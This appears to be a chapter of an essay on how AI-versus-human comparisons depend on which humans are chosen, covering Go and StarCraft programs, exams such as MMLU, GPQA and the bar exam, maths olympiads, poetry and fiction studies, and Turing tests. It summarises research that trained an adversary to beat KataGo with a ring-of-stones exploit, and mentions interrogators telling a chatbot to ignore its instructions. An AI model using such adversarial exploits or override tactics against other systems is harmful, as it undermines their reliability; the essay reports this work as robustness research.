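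That version ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official servers. This is an extraordinary result, but it doesn't show that the program was the best player. Among 100,000 players, 200 would still rank above it. On Google DeepMind's ladder of levels, it would probably be "Virtuoso", not "Superhuman". DeepMind quoted a professional player who admired its play but said it didn't feel superhuman, or beyond what a person could theoretically reach. AlphaStar never played a full match against the reigning world champion under the stricter conditions, so nobody found out whether it would have won.

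### Losing to an amateur after beating the champion

In 2022, five years after AI's superiority over humans at Go seemed settled, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a freely available program far stronger than any human. The opponent could play unlimited practice games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it learned to steer the game into positions that KataGo misjudged. It did not need to play Go well to do this.

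The earliest version exploited the scoring by getting KataGo to pass too soon. This lost the game under the strict rules that computers use, although human players would have given KataGo the win. Go players reasonably objected that this was a technicality. The researchers then found an attack that works under ordinary rules too. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones, and slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that made it superhuman.

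Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. Yet the attacking program was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it easily.

Amateurs beat the attacker, professionals beat amateurs, KataGo beats professionals, and the attacker beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't describe this cycle because they give each player a single number for strength. The formula would rate the attacker about 600 points above KataGo for scoring 97% against it, and further still above the human champion, although the attacker loses to amateurs.

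KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training, which made the known attack much less effective. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three kinds of defence, including repeated training against new attackers and a different neural network design. Some stopped the old attacks, but none held up against attackers trained specifically to beat them, and most of the new attacks again used rings of stones. The original attack may therefore fail against an updated program, but a patient opponent can probably still find another.

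People who doubt that Go programs understand the game can reasonably cite this, because an attentive amateur would notice that a huge group of stones was about to die. The comparison isn't quite fair to the programs, though. No champion has had to face an opponent who could practice against a frozen copy of her for millions of games. A human who lost to the ring once would also be wary of it in the next game, while KataGo keeps the weakness until somebody retrains it.

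The attacks don't diminish AlphaGo's wins either. Lee and Ke tried to win and lost, and it is still true that a program could beat the best human players under tournament conditions. The attacks count against a stronger claim, that such a program is better than people in every position and against every opponent. Neither Fredkin's prize nor Ke required the stronger claim to be true, but a hospital or an air force might care much more about it, since its systems may face unusual cases or deliberate enemies.

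## Exams: from average test-takers to specialists and medallists

Exams have no equivalent of chess ratings. To compare a model's exam score with people's, somebody has to recruit people, have them answer the questions, and decide whether they are a suitable comparison group. Test designers have often skipped part of this work. Some well-known claims about how models compare with experts rely on human scores that were partly guesses or that nobody had collected.

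### Who the humans were

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which was the standard exam for language models for several years. Its 15,908 multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine, and include practice questions for real exams.

The ordinary people in the comparison were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks online. They got 34.5% right. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gets 25%. Suppose a person knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. Their expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which rearranges to

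*k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75.

The crowd workers' *k* is about 13%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in the same paper, a *k* of about 25%, so a model had already beaten this group when the benchmark came out. Hendrycks and colleagues stressed that the best models fell short of expert accuracy in all 57 subjects, and they didn't call GPT-3's result human-level.

They had deliberately chosen subjects that people have to study, and the crowd workers mostly hadn't studied them, so experts were the more natural comparison from the start. The choice looks like escalation because they knew GPT-3's score when they wrote this.

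No experts took the test, so the paper's expert score of 89.8% is an estimate. Where exam results were available, the researchers used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. For the other subjects, they made what they call an educated guess. Leading models now score above 90%, which is usually taken to mean that they have surpassed experts, but if the guesses were a few points too low, a model that scores 91% would still be below expert level.

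GPQA, a set of 448 science questions, has a much better human baseline because people answered the actual questions. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote them to be hard to look up. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access.

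The 65% combines specialists' scores in their own fields, such as physicists on physics and biologists on biology, so it isn't any one person's score on the whole test. Suppose a third of the questions came from each of three sciences, and a biologist scored 65% on biology and 34% on the other two, the same as the skilled outsiders. Her overall score would be (65 + 34 + 34)/3, or about 44%. A model that scored 55% would do worse than specialists in their own fields but better than a typical specialist taking the whole test, so people could honestly describe it as either below or above expert level.

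Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The designers kept a question only if both of the experts who checked it got it right and most of the non-experts got it wrong. Those experts would therefore score 100% on the subset, so a fair baseline has to come from different people. Romero and colleagues put expert accuracy at about 70%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a best score of 96.0%. The gap of about 26 points is too large to explain by a sample of scientists who happened to do slightly worse than usual.

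Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions. One question asks how many tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe a marked gap between the models and the "expert human frontier" in their paper on the exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. But the paper's main text reports no human score, and "expert-level" describes the people who wrote and reviewed the questions.

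The exam's contributors together should get nearly everything right, since each question has an author who knows the answer. A single contributor would probably do very badly, because someone who knows about hummingbird tendons is unlikely to read Palmyrene inscriptions. The highest score in OpenAI's table is 65.0%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with tools. That is almost certainly far above what any individual would score, but still well below what a thousand specialists would score by pooling their knowledge.

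| Test | Human score | Who the humans were | Leading AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5% | Crowd workers | Over 90% |
| MMLU | 89.8% (estimate) | Exam candidates at the 95th percentile | Over 90% |
| GPQA | 34% | Skilled non-experts with web access | 96.0% (Diamond subset) |
| GPQA | 65% | People with or studying for a PhD in the field | 96.0% (Diamond subset) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | None reported | – | 65.0% (with tools) |

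Other comparisons of people and models have been about as careless. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review of human baselines in AI research, by Kevin Wei and colleagues, for three common faults: researchers test a few people who happen to be available, give people and models different questions, and don't report how uncertain the human score is. In 2023 Simone Tedeschi and colleagues had made similar complaints about SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, and SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, on which models had supposedly become superhuman. Among other things, researchers had scored the models on the full test and the people on a small sample of it, and some of the official answers were wrong.

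Such faults can make a model look better or worse than it is. Bored crowd workers who click through the questions lower the human baseline, and an overly generous estimate of expert performance raises it. So someone who asks for a better baseline isn't necessarily raising the standard. If the Mechanical Turk workers had earned a bonus for every correct answer and scored 45%, GPT-3 would have dropped from above the human baseline to just below it, even though the baseline still came from the same kind of people.

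### Why the questions keep getting harder

GPQA Diamond shows how saturation pushes designers to write harder exams. The evaluation company Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, and its *GPQA Diamond* page gives saturation as the reason. On its final table, from September 2026, the best model scored 95.45% and the fifth-best 93.94%, or 189 and 186 correct answers out of 198. The standard error of a 95% score on 198 questions is √(0.95 × 0.05/198), or about 1.5 percentage points. That is as large as the gap between first and fifth place, so the test is almost no help in choosing between those models.

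The replacement exam has to contain questions that the models get wrong. Once models do better than specialists on a certain kind of question, many specialists will usually get a harder question of that kind wrong too, so the human standard rises as a by-product.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, models passed the human score on GLUE, a language test, within a year of its release in 2018, and roughly matched people on its successor, SuperGLUE, about a year after its release. These tests mostly covered things that ordinary people can do without special study, and the common-sense tests of the same period covered abilities that nearly every child has. MMLU then covered material that people have to learn. GPQA tested what PhD students know about their own subject, and Humanity's Last Exam then tested knowledge that only a handful of people have, such as specialist details about hummingbirds.

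Hendrycks and colleagues also took the near-human scores on the older tests as a sign that the tests were missing important parts of language understanding, because models were still well below people at understanding language as a whole. On its own, this argument is circular, since it assumes that models can't understand language and concludes that any test they pass must be a bad one. But the researchers had other evidence. GPT-3, for instance, could complete a description of the rule for the order of arithmetic operations and then give 3 as the answer to (1 + 1) × 2. The existing tests also barely touched most of the material in the encyclopaedias and thousands of books that models train on, which was a shortcoming regardless of how models scored against people.

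MMLU was created in the hope that it would be "an enduring and informative goalpost". It lasted longer than the tests it replaced, but Humanity's Last Exam cites scores above 90% on MMLU as a reason for creating a new test.

Their method shows how far saturation can shape an exam. Before anyone reviewed a question, the organisers gave it to several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong, and reviewers cut these to 2,500. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored 2.7% and its o1 model 8.0%. The designers admit that the filter partly caused these low scores. Four professors would also do badly on an exam made up of questions they had already got wrong, however much they knew. The opening scores were therefore weak evidence of how far models were from experts, although later improvements on the same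 questions still show progress.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, argues in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that benchmark designers should now aim "well above human expert ability". Reasoning tests usually have four features: the questions are text only, the answers are easy to mark, the work takes no more than several hours, and human experts can do it. Epoch thinks models have become too good for tests with all four, so designers have to give up at least one.

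A test can use questions that nobody has answered, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. Epoch has collected mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a computer program can check. Another option is a task with no top mark, such as making a piece of software run as fast as possible. Such a test stays useful after a model has passed the best human result, which is just a point on the scale.

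This is a good argument about measurement, and it doesn't depend on any view about what intelligence is. But saturation explains only why designers needed a new test, not why the test had to be for experts. They could have given up one of the other ingredients and kept testing things that ordinary people can do, as Epoch's own staff did with a piece of IKEA furniture. They laid out the parts, gave the models the instruction manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models scored about 40%, while Epoch's rough trials suggest that people can do the task in well under half an hour.

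Human baselines also become more difficult to maintain as tests get harder. Romero and colleagues point out that a baseline isn't very useful once designers have replaced the test with a harder one. Each replacement needs new people to take it, and fewer people are qualified each time.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half the marks come from multiple-choice questions and half from written work. GPT-4 scored 298, and the usual pass mark is 270.

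VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports the dispute that followed. Eric Martínez, then a PhD candidate at MIT, argued that GPT-4 really ranked around the 68th percentile. He questioned which people it had done better than, not whether it had passed.

The organisation that writes the bar exam doesn't publish percentiles, so people estimate them from other sources. The 90th percentile figure for GPT-4 matches a chart for the exam Illinois held in February 2019. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-time takers. On the chart for a July exam in the same state, GPT-4 is at about the 68th percentile.

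July candidates also include some people retaking the exam, so Martínez next estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time candidates alone, assuming their scores follow a normal distribution. He then excluded everyone who would have failed, leaving only people who could become lawyers.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
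| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 wrote nothing new between the first row and the last. One set of answers puts it in the top tenth or slightly below the middle, depending only on the people in the comparison. (Martínez gives both 45 and 48 for the bottom left figure, in different places.)

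The last step is simple enough to check. If a fraction *P* of all first-time candidates scored below GPT-4, and a fraction *F* failed, then its percentile among those who passed is

(*P* − *F*)/(1 − *F*).

GPT-4's score of 298 was higher than those of 62% of first-time candidates, so *P* is 0.62. Martínez's mean score for these candidates was 287.6. If their scores follow a normal curve with that mean and 62% of them below 298, about 30% of the candidates failed. The formula then gives (0.62 − 0.30)/0.70, so GPT-4 outscored about 46% of those who passed. Its percentile is lower in this group because nearly half of the candidates it had outscored were people who failed.

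I don't think the move from February to July candidates was an evasion, even though it came after a result that alarmed many people in the legal profession. OpenAI's claim was about "test takers", which any reader would have taken to mean the usual range of candidates, whereas most of the people in the February figures had recently failed the exam. Martínez checked the claim against the group it named. The same correction would have raised GPT-4's rank if the February candidates had been unusually strong.

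Restricting the comparison to people who passed, by contrast, is escalation in the strict sense. It makes sense if someone wants to know how GPT-4 compares with lawyers, which is what many readers probably took the headline to be about. But it doesn't show that the claim about test-takers was wrong, which the July figures show on their own.

According to VnExpress, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 rejected Martínez's conclusion. His estimates have weak points, since they rely on Illinois data, the normal distribution and an assumption about how widely first-time candidates' scores vary. But the data and assumptions would have to be badly wrong for the 90th-percentile figure to hold, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for that figure.

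GPT-4's mark on the written half of the exam may also be unreliable. Official graders train for the job, use a detailed marking guide and practise on the same set of essays until their marks agree. The researchers who marked GPT-4's work were lawyers, but they reported no such guide or training. They compared its answers with sample good answers from Maryland, whose own marks are unknown. However, they also gave some of GPT-4's answers to independent lawyers, who didn't know their source and marked them at least as highly. If the true mark for the written work was nine points lower, GPT-4's rank on that half among first-time candidates would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th.

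The test conditions also affected GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half. When Martínez gave it only the questions, it got 70.9% right. With detailed instructions and some worked examples, it got 79.5%. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles, a larger difference than he found by changing the comparison group from July candidates to people who passed.

Ranking people by their scores on this exam is also odd. Candidates need 270 to become lawyers in most of the states that use it and gain little by scoring 310, so many presumably stop studying when they feel safe. The exam is good at showing who has reached the passing score, and there was never serious doubt that GPT-4 had.

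### From silver medals to full marks

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) avoids several of these difficulties. All contestants get the same six problems, worth seven points each, and try as hard as they can. In 2025 the official judges marked some AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Epoch AI considers this a good model for testing AI on work that is hard to mark, because the judges had refined their methods over decades before any AI entered. It suggests doing the same with law review articles or best-paper prizes at research conferences.

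At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Google's systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, but took two to three days, while the students had nine hours. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of the 42 points, a gold-medal score (Richard Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Dawn quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming Google's result and calling its solutions "astonishing in many respects".

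About a tenth of the students won gold, so both systems outperformed roughly nine in ten contestants, all of whom were among the best young mathematicians in their countries. The news agency AFP headlined its report *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025), referring to five students who got full marks.

The charge of moving the goalposts is only partly fair here. A gold medal had been the target for years, and the headline instead compared the machines with five people. But the report said clearly that the systems had reached gold level for the first time, and in a contest it is normal to ask who came top. AFP also kept to its standard in July 2026, when two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported perfect scores. The agency's story, published in The Straits Times as *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), treated full marks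 as matching humans.

Only seven of the 666 students, about 1%, got full marks that year. The companies announced the scores themselves. Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, said that it had submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading, had received the problems only after the students had finished, and had given the model no human help. The report includes no confirmation from the IMO like the one Dolinar gave Google the year before. An investor, Deedy Das, said that four other models also scored 42 when he gave them the problems, but the report doesn't identify who marked their solutions. Perfect scores from several models are believable given how they did in 2025, though the evidence for each one is weaker.

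Once an AI scores the maximum 42 points at the Olympiad, the contest can't be used to raise the standard further. Its contestants are also all under 20, so a critic who still wants to compare the AI with the best living mathematicians needs a different test and can reasonably ask for one.

### Problems that nobody has solved

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. A little over a year later, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. Epoch had found that 42% of all FrontierMath problems needed fixing, which suggests how hard it is to set a reliable exam at this level, where the few people who can do the problems also have to check the answers.

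A Tier 4 problem has an answer its author already knows. The next step up is to ask for something no human has done. OpenAI reported two such results about prime numbers along with Astra. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced that bound to 240, and OpenAI says Astra helped reduce it to 186. The other result improves part of a formula for unusually large gaps between primes, which OpenAI says had not changed for more than 80 years. OpenAI published both proofs, so mathematicians can check them.

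This standard no longer has a comparison group in the ordinary sense, because a model's results are compared with everything people have written down. It is therefore important to know what has already been written. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and Thomas Bloom maintains a public list of them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten, but it had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom explained that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5's work was a useful literature search. Models have since produced proofs for some of the listed problems, and mathematicians accept these proofs as new.

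Even a new proof can be hard to interpret, because some open problems have defeated generations of good mathematicians and others have hardly been tried. Solving a neglected problem shows that a model can do original work, but perhaps a competent graduate student could have solved it in a free month. So "no human has done it" isn't always a higher standard than "the best human can do it". The gap between primes is better evidence in this respect, since strong mathematicians had been working on it and the record shows how far they had got.

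### What an exam lets examiners assume

All these exams, from MMLU upwards, face the objection that examiners can infer other abilities from a person's pass but not from a machine's. There is decent evidence that some of these inferences fail for machines, or did for older models. Compared with people who passed the bar exam, GPT-4 ranked at the 69th percentile on the multiple-choice half but at the 15th on the written half. OpenAI reported that it ranked between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school exam in English literature. Human lawyers have uneven abilities too, but one who could pass the bar and wrote about novels worse than most schoolchildren taking that exam would be unusual.

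People also expect an expert to know when she doesn't know. Humanity's Last Exam has models state their confidence in each answer and compares it with how often they are right. A model that was always 90% sure and right 3% of the time would be off by 87 points. GPT-4o was off by 89 and most of the other models by more than 70, so they were usually confident and wrong. The later GPT-5 was off by 50. The paper has no such figures for people, so we can only guess how much better a specialist would do.

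The best test of the objection is to compare how models with nearly the same exam score do on other tasks. OpenAI's table allows a rough version of this, and the result supports the objection, with some reservations. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3% on GPQA Diamond, less than a point below Astra. Someone who had seen only the exam scores would have expected the two to be about equally useful, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line, Gemini scored 19.1% and Astra 57.9%. They did score about the same on DeepSWE, another coding test, where Gemini got 73.8% and Astra 74.1%. OpenAI also compiled the table and had an interest in how its rival looked, and saturation makes the exam scores close together anyway.

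Even if we accept the objection, the exam results have value. A model that gets 96% on GPQA Diamond can answer difficult science questions better than most scientists in the relevant field, and anyone who said beforehand that no machine would do so was wrong. "Humanity's Last Exam" says that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but "would not alone suggest" AGI or the ability to do research independently. The paper set this limit when its best reported score was 25.3%, so applying it to a model that eventually gets 95% wouldn't be moving the goalposts.

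The objection also exaggerates how much exams establish about people. Licensing boards don't assume that everyone who passes a written paper has the abilities it leaves out. A doctor who passes has also spent years at medical school and then works under supervision, where senior colleagues can see whether she notices a deteriorating patient or admits when a case is beyond her ability. Somebody who wants a supervised trial before a hospital relies on a medical model, whatever it scored, is asking for the same kind of supervision that every junior doctor has.

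## Writing and conversation: from ordinary readers to leading authors and expert judges

Exam questions have official answers, but whether a story is good or a conversation sounds human depends on who is judging. Some studies of AI writing have changed the human writers and the judges at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change produced the result.

### Famous poets and readers who rarely read poetry

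The best-known study of AI poetry used work by some of the strongest human writers but quite ordinary judges. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, took five poems by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write short imitations of each poet and kept the first five, regardless of quality.

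In one experiment, 1,634 people each read the ten poems for a single poet and tried to say which were real. They did slightly worse than chance, and took ChatGPT's poems for human work more often than the real ones. In the other, 696 people rated poems for 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Raters who weren't told who wrote the poems preferred ChatGPT's. The researchers told other raters that AI had written the poems, or that people had. According to Nature Asia, raters who thought they were reading AI gave lower marks on 13 of the qualities, whoever had written the poem. Blind comparisons are therefore better evidence about the writing itself.

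About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds didn't know their assigned poet at all. Porter and Machery think these readers liked ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to follow, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence.

Ernest Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, objects to the word "indistinguishable". He offers a simple rule: attribute a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88% of the time on both ChatGPT's poems and the real ones, and the real poems it gets wrong are five sonnets by Shakespeare and one poem by Allen Ginsberg. Davis devised the rule after seeing the poems, which inflates its accuracy on them, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of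 human verse. He also noticed that one of ChatGPT's "imitations" was just the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, so the study counted readers as wrong if they correctly credited it to Chaucer.

So the poems differed in ways that readers could have used if they had known what to look for. Participants with more experience of poetry did no better than the rest, but few had much experience, so this is weak evidence about experts.

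### From film synopses to Patricio Pron

One research group raised the standard openly, beginning with average writers and ordinary readers. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing*, Marco, Rello and Gonzalo (2024) trained BART-large, a small language model from 2019, to write a film synopsis from a title. They compared its synopses with human ones for real but little-known films, mostly from Wikipedia and film databases. The judges were 68 business students, split among three versions of the experiment. In the blind version, the model's synopses averaged 2.11 on a scale from 0 to 4 and the human ones 1.85. The human synopses scored slightly higher on creativity, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

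The human baseline was weak. The human writers were describing existing films, while the model could invent any plot that suited the title, so it isn't surprising that readers found the model's synopses more relevant to their titles. People summarising plots for Wikipedia also aren't usually trying to be creative.

The group then asked whether AI could compete with a top novelist. *Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) matched GPT-4 Turbo against Patricio Pron, a prize-winning Argentine novelist. The paper cites AI's earlier success against average writers as the reason for moving to "the next level", and compares the contest to Deep Blue's match with Kasparov. Each side proposed 30 titles for imaginary films, then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for each of the 60 titles. GPT-4 wrote one set in Spanish and another in English.

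Six critics and literary scholars marked the texts from 0 to 3. Pron averaged 1.94 for creativity, about twice GPT-4's score. He averaged 1.70 for originality of style, while GPT-4 averaged 0.63 in English and 0.36 in Spanish. GPT-4 received the top mark for creativity 11 times out of 360, but never from two judges for the same text. It wrote better from Pron's titles than from its own, whereas Pron did about as well with either. He disliked GPT-4's titles so much that he tried to take them in a completely different direction.

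Marco and colleagues conclude that matching average writers is much easier than matching the best. That is probably right, but they changed the writer, the judges, the model and the length of the text, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to Pron. They acknowledge that ordinary readers might not have seen the same gap. The business students might even have preferred GPT-4.

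In *Art or Artifice?*, a 2024 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, ten creative-writing experts applied 14 pass-or-fail tests to 48 stories, some by professional authors and the rest by language models. The models' stories passed a tenth to a third as many tests as the professionals'. Marco and colleagues point out that the tasks weren't equal, because the professionals' stories had already been published, while the models had to write from summaries of them.

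All these results are for models from 2024 or earlier, which are now several generations old. By late 2025, Chakrabarty himself had led a study that found a way to reverse the experts' verdict.

### Training a model on one author

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, kept the same human writers but varied the judges and the AI. The writers were 28 people from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in creative writing. Each excerpt was at most 450 words long and imitated one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged the excerpts without knowing which were human-written. The writers never judged their own excerpts.

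GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first wrote from the same instructions and 20 sample passages as the human writers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, except for the passages it would have to imitate.

The paper reports the results as odds ratios, which can make preferences look larger than they are. For general readers' view of the fine-tuned models' writing, it gives an odds ratio of 5.42 and also a 0.70 probability of choosing the AI excerpt. Those fit together if the ratio compares the odds of choosing AI, 0.70/0.30, with the odds of choosing the human, 0.30/0.70. If *p* is the probability of choosing AI, then

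OR = (*p*/(1 − *p*))², and so *p* = √OR/(1 + √OR).

This formula reproduces all four probabilities that the paper gives for fine-tuned models. Applying it to the prompted models as well gives the following shares of choices that went to AI:

| AI | Judges | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | MFA-trained | 29% | 27% |
| Prompted | General readers | 51% | 57% |
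| Fine-tuned | MFA-trained | 74% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 80% | 70% |

With the prompted models, the two groups of judges disagreed about which excerpts were better written. Fine-tuning led the experts to agree with the other group, although the 58% figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 63%.

A critic can still say that AI hasn't matched leading authors. The human writers were talented people near the start of their careers, and they were imitating another author's style, which isn't what most novelists train to do. They also worked from 20 passages, while each model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works. Nobody compared the quality of the models' excerpts with that of the famous authors' own. But the study undermines the claim that trained readers will always prefer trained writers to a machine.

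### Whether experts see more or like different things

In these studies, the choice of judges seems to have mattered more than the choice of writers. Ordinary readers preferred AI writing to the work of film-site contributors, MFA-trained writers and even some of the most famous poets in English. Expert readers preferred the human writing whenever the AI worked from a prompt alone. When the groups disagree, the experts may be noticing something that others miss, or they may have different tastes. A poetry professor quoted in the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* suggests that ordinary readers' liking for AI poems may be simply a matter of taste.

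The experts agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of the prompted models' writing, kappa was 0.41 for MFA-trained readers and 0.08 for general readers. With the fine-tuned models, it rose to 0.67 for MFA-trained readers, although they chose AI only 58% of the time. They must often have agreed in favour of a human excerpt and often in favour of an AI one, so they were evidently responding to something in the texts. But people who attend similar writing programmes may also learn to like the same things, and we can't tell from kappa how much of the agreement comes from that.

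The experts in the study seem to have been responding partly to a recognizable AI style. A program for detecting AI writing flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts, and the more likely it rated an excerpt to be AI-written, the less the MFA-trained readers liked it. Clichés explained about 16% of that relationship. After fine-tuning, the program flagged only 3% of excerpts, and the relationship largely disappeared. General readers hadn't minded the AI style even before fine-tuning.

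The example of clichés suggests that the experts were doing both. Someone who has read thousands of stories is better placed to know whether a phrase is overused, which is a question of fact. Whether it spoils the story is closer to taste, and a reader who has never seen the phrase before may reasonably enjoy it.

Some ordinary readers seem to miss things. When Porter and Machery's participants explained their guesses, they complained that a poem didn't make sense more often when a human had written it. Someone who mistakes a difficult line for nonsense might change her mind about the poem once it is explained, but someone who understands the line and still prefers something cheerful has a different taste. Researchers could distinguish the two by explaining the poems and asking people to rate them again, but none of these studies did.

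Davis accepts both possibilities. He says it is close to an objective truth that a Whitman poem in the study is better than ChatGPT's imitation, but that preferring the "cheery, shallow" one may be perfectly reasonable. He also recalls an experiment, published in 1929, in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students poems without the poets' names. Some students praised empty bombast and sneered at John Donne and D. H. Lawrence. Critics thus distrusted untrained readers long before machines could write poems those readers liked, so asking for experts to judge AI poetry isn't a new requirement invented to keep machines out. The experts' verdict on the fine-tuned models also shows that AI can meet this requirement, at least in short imitations.

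### The best humans at thinking of ideas

Psychologists often test creativity with tasks that have many possible answers, such as the alternate uses task, in which people think of unusual uses for ordinary objects like a pencil or a rope. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, gave this task to 256 people and three chatbots. The chatbots did better on average, partly because some of the people's ideas were poor, but the best human ideas matched or beat the chatbots' ideas.

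The title slightly overstates this result. The researchers also compared the average scores for the best answer from each attempt, and AI was ahead on this measure too. Koivisto and Grassini's *Author Correction* (2024) fixed an error in the analysis without changing that result. Only a few top scorers therefore kept up with AI, and a typical person's best idea was worse than a chatbot's.

Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models*, found that GPT-4 outscored 151 people on three such tests. But scores like these depend on how people are tested. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated Koivisto and Grassini's experiment but gave people better instructions and more time. AI was still ahead on average, but its lead in best answers was no longer statistically significant.

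Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using data from 100,000 people. The main task was to name ten words as different in meaning from one another as possible. The best models beat the average person, but the more creative half of the participants scored higher on average than any model, and the top tenth were further ahead. *Scientific Reports* published the study in 2026, but a first version appeared in 2024, so the models are older than the publication date suggests.

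A model can lose to "the more creative half" and still outscore most people. If scores follow a normal curve, the average of the top half is about 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, so a model just below that level would outscore roughly 78% of individuals. Because the test itself determined who was in the top half, some people were there through luck and would score lower if they took it again.

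Even a perfect score on a test of thinking up odd uses for a pencil wouldn't show that a model could write a good novel. The test is a proxy for creativity, and writing a novel also takes many other skills.

### How long the interrogator gets

Turing's judge was an average interrogator. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game well enough to fool such a person at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

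Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Interrogators talked to the person and the AI system at the same time, for at most five minutes. Over 1,023 games, the share of interrogators who picked the AI system was:

| System | Picked as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 56% |
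| LLaMa-3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

Chen and colleagues use the top result as evidence of general intelligence. Jones and Bergen used a stricter standard than the 30% in Turing's forecast, since they counted a system as passing only if interrogators couldn't reliably pick out the human, which means a score of around 50%. A good reason for this, unrelated to language models, is that online workers picked ELIZA as the human 27% of the time, so a program that follows a short list of rules can nearly reach 30%.

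The model's persona was a rather shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't show much knowledge of the world. The typical game had only eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%, so most were judging whether somebody had a believable personality.

Expert interrogators might therefore do better. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the system to ignore its instructions, and an expert would know to try these tactics. But people who said they knew a lot about language models weren't consistently more accurate. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, running longer tests and paying interrogators for correct answers.

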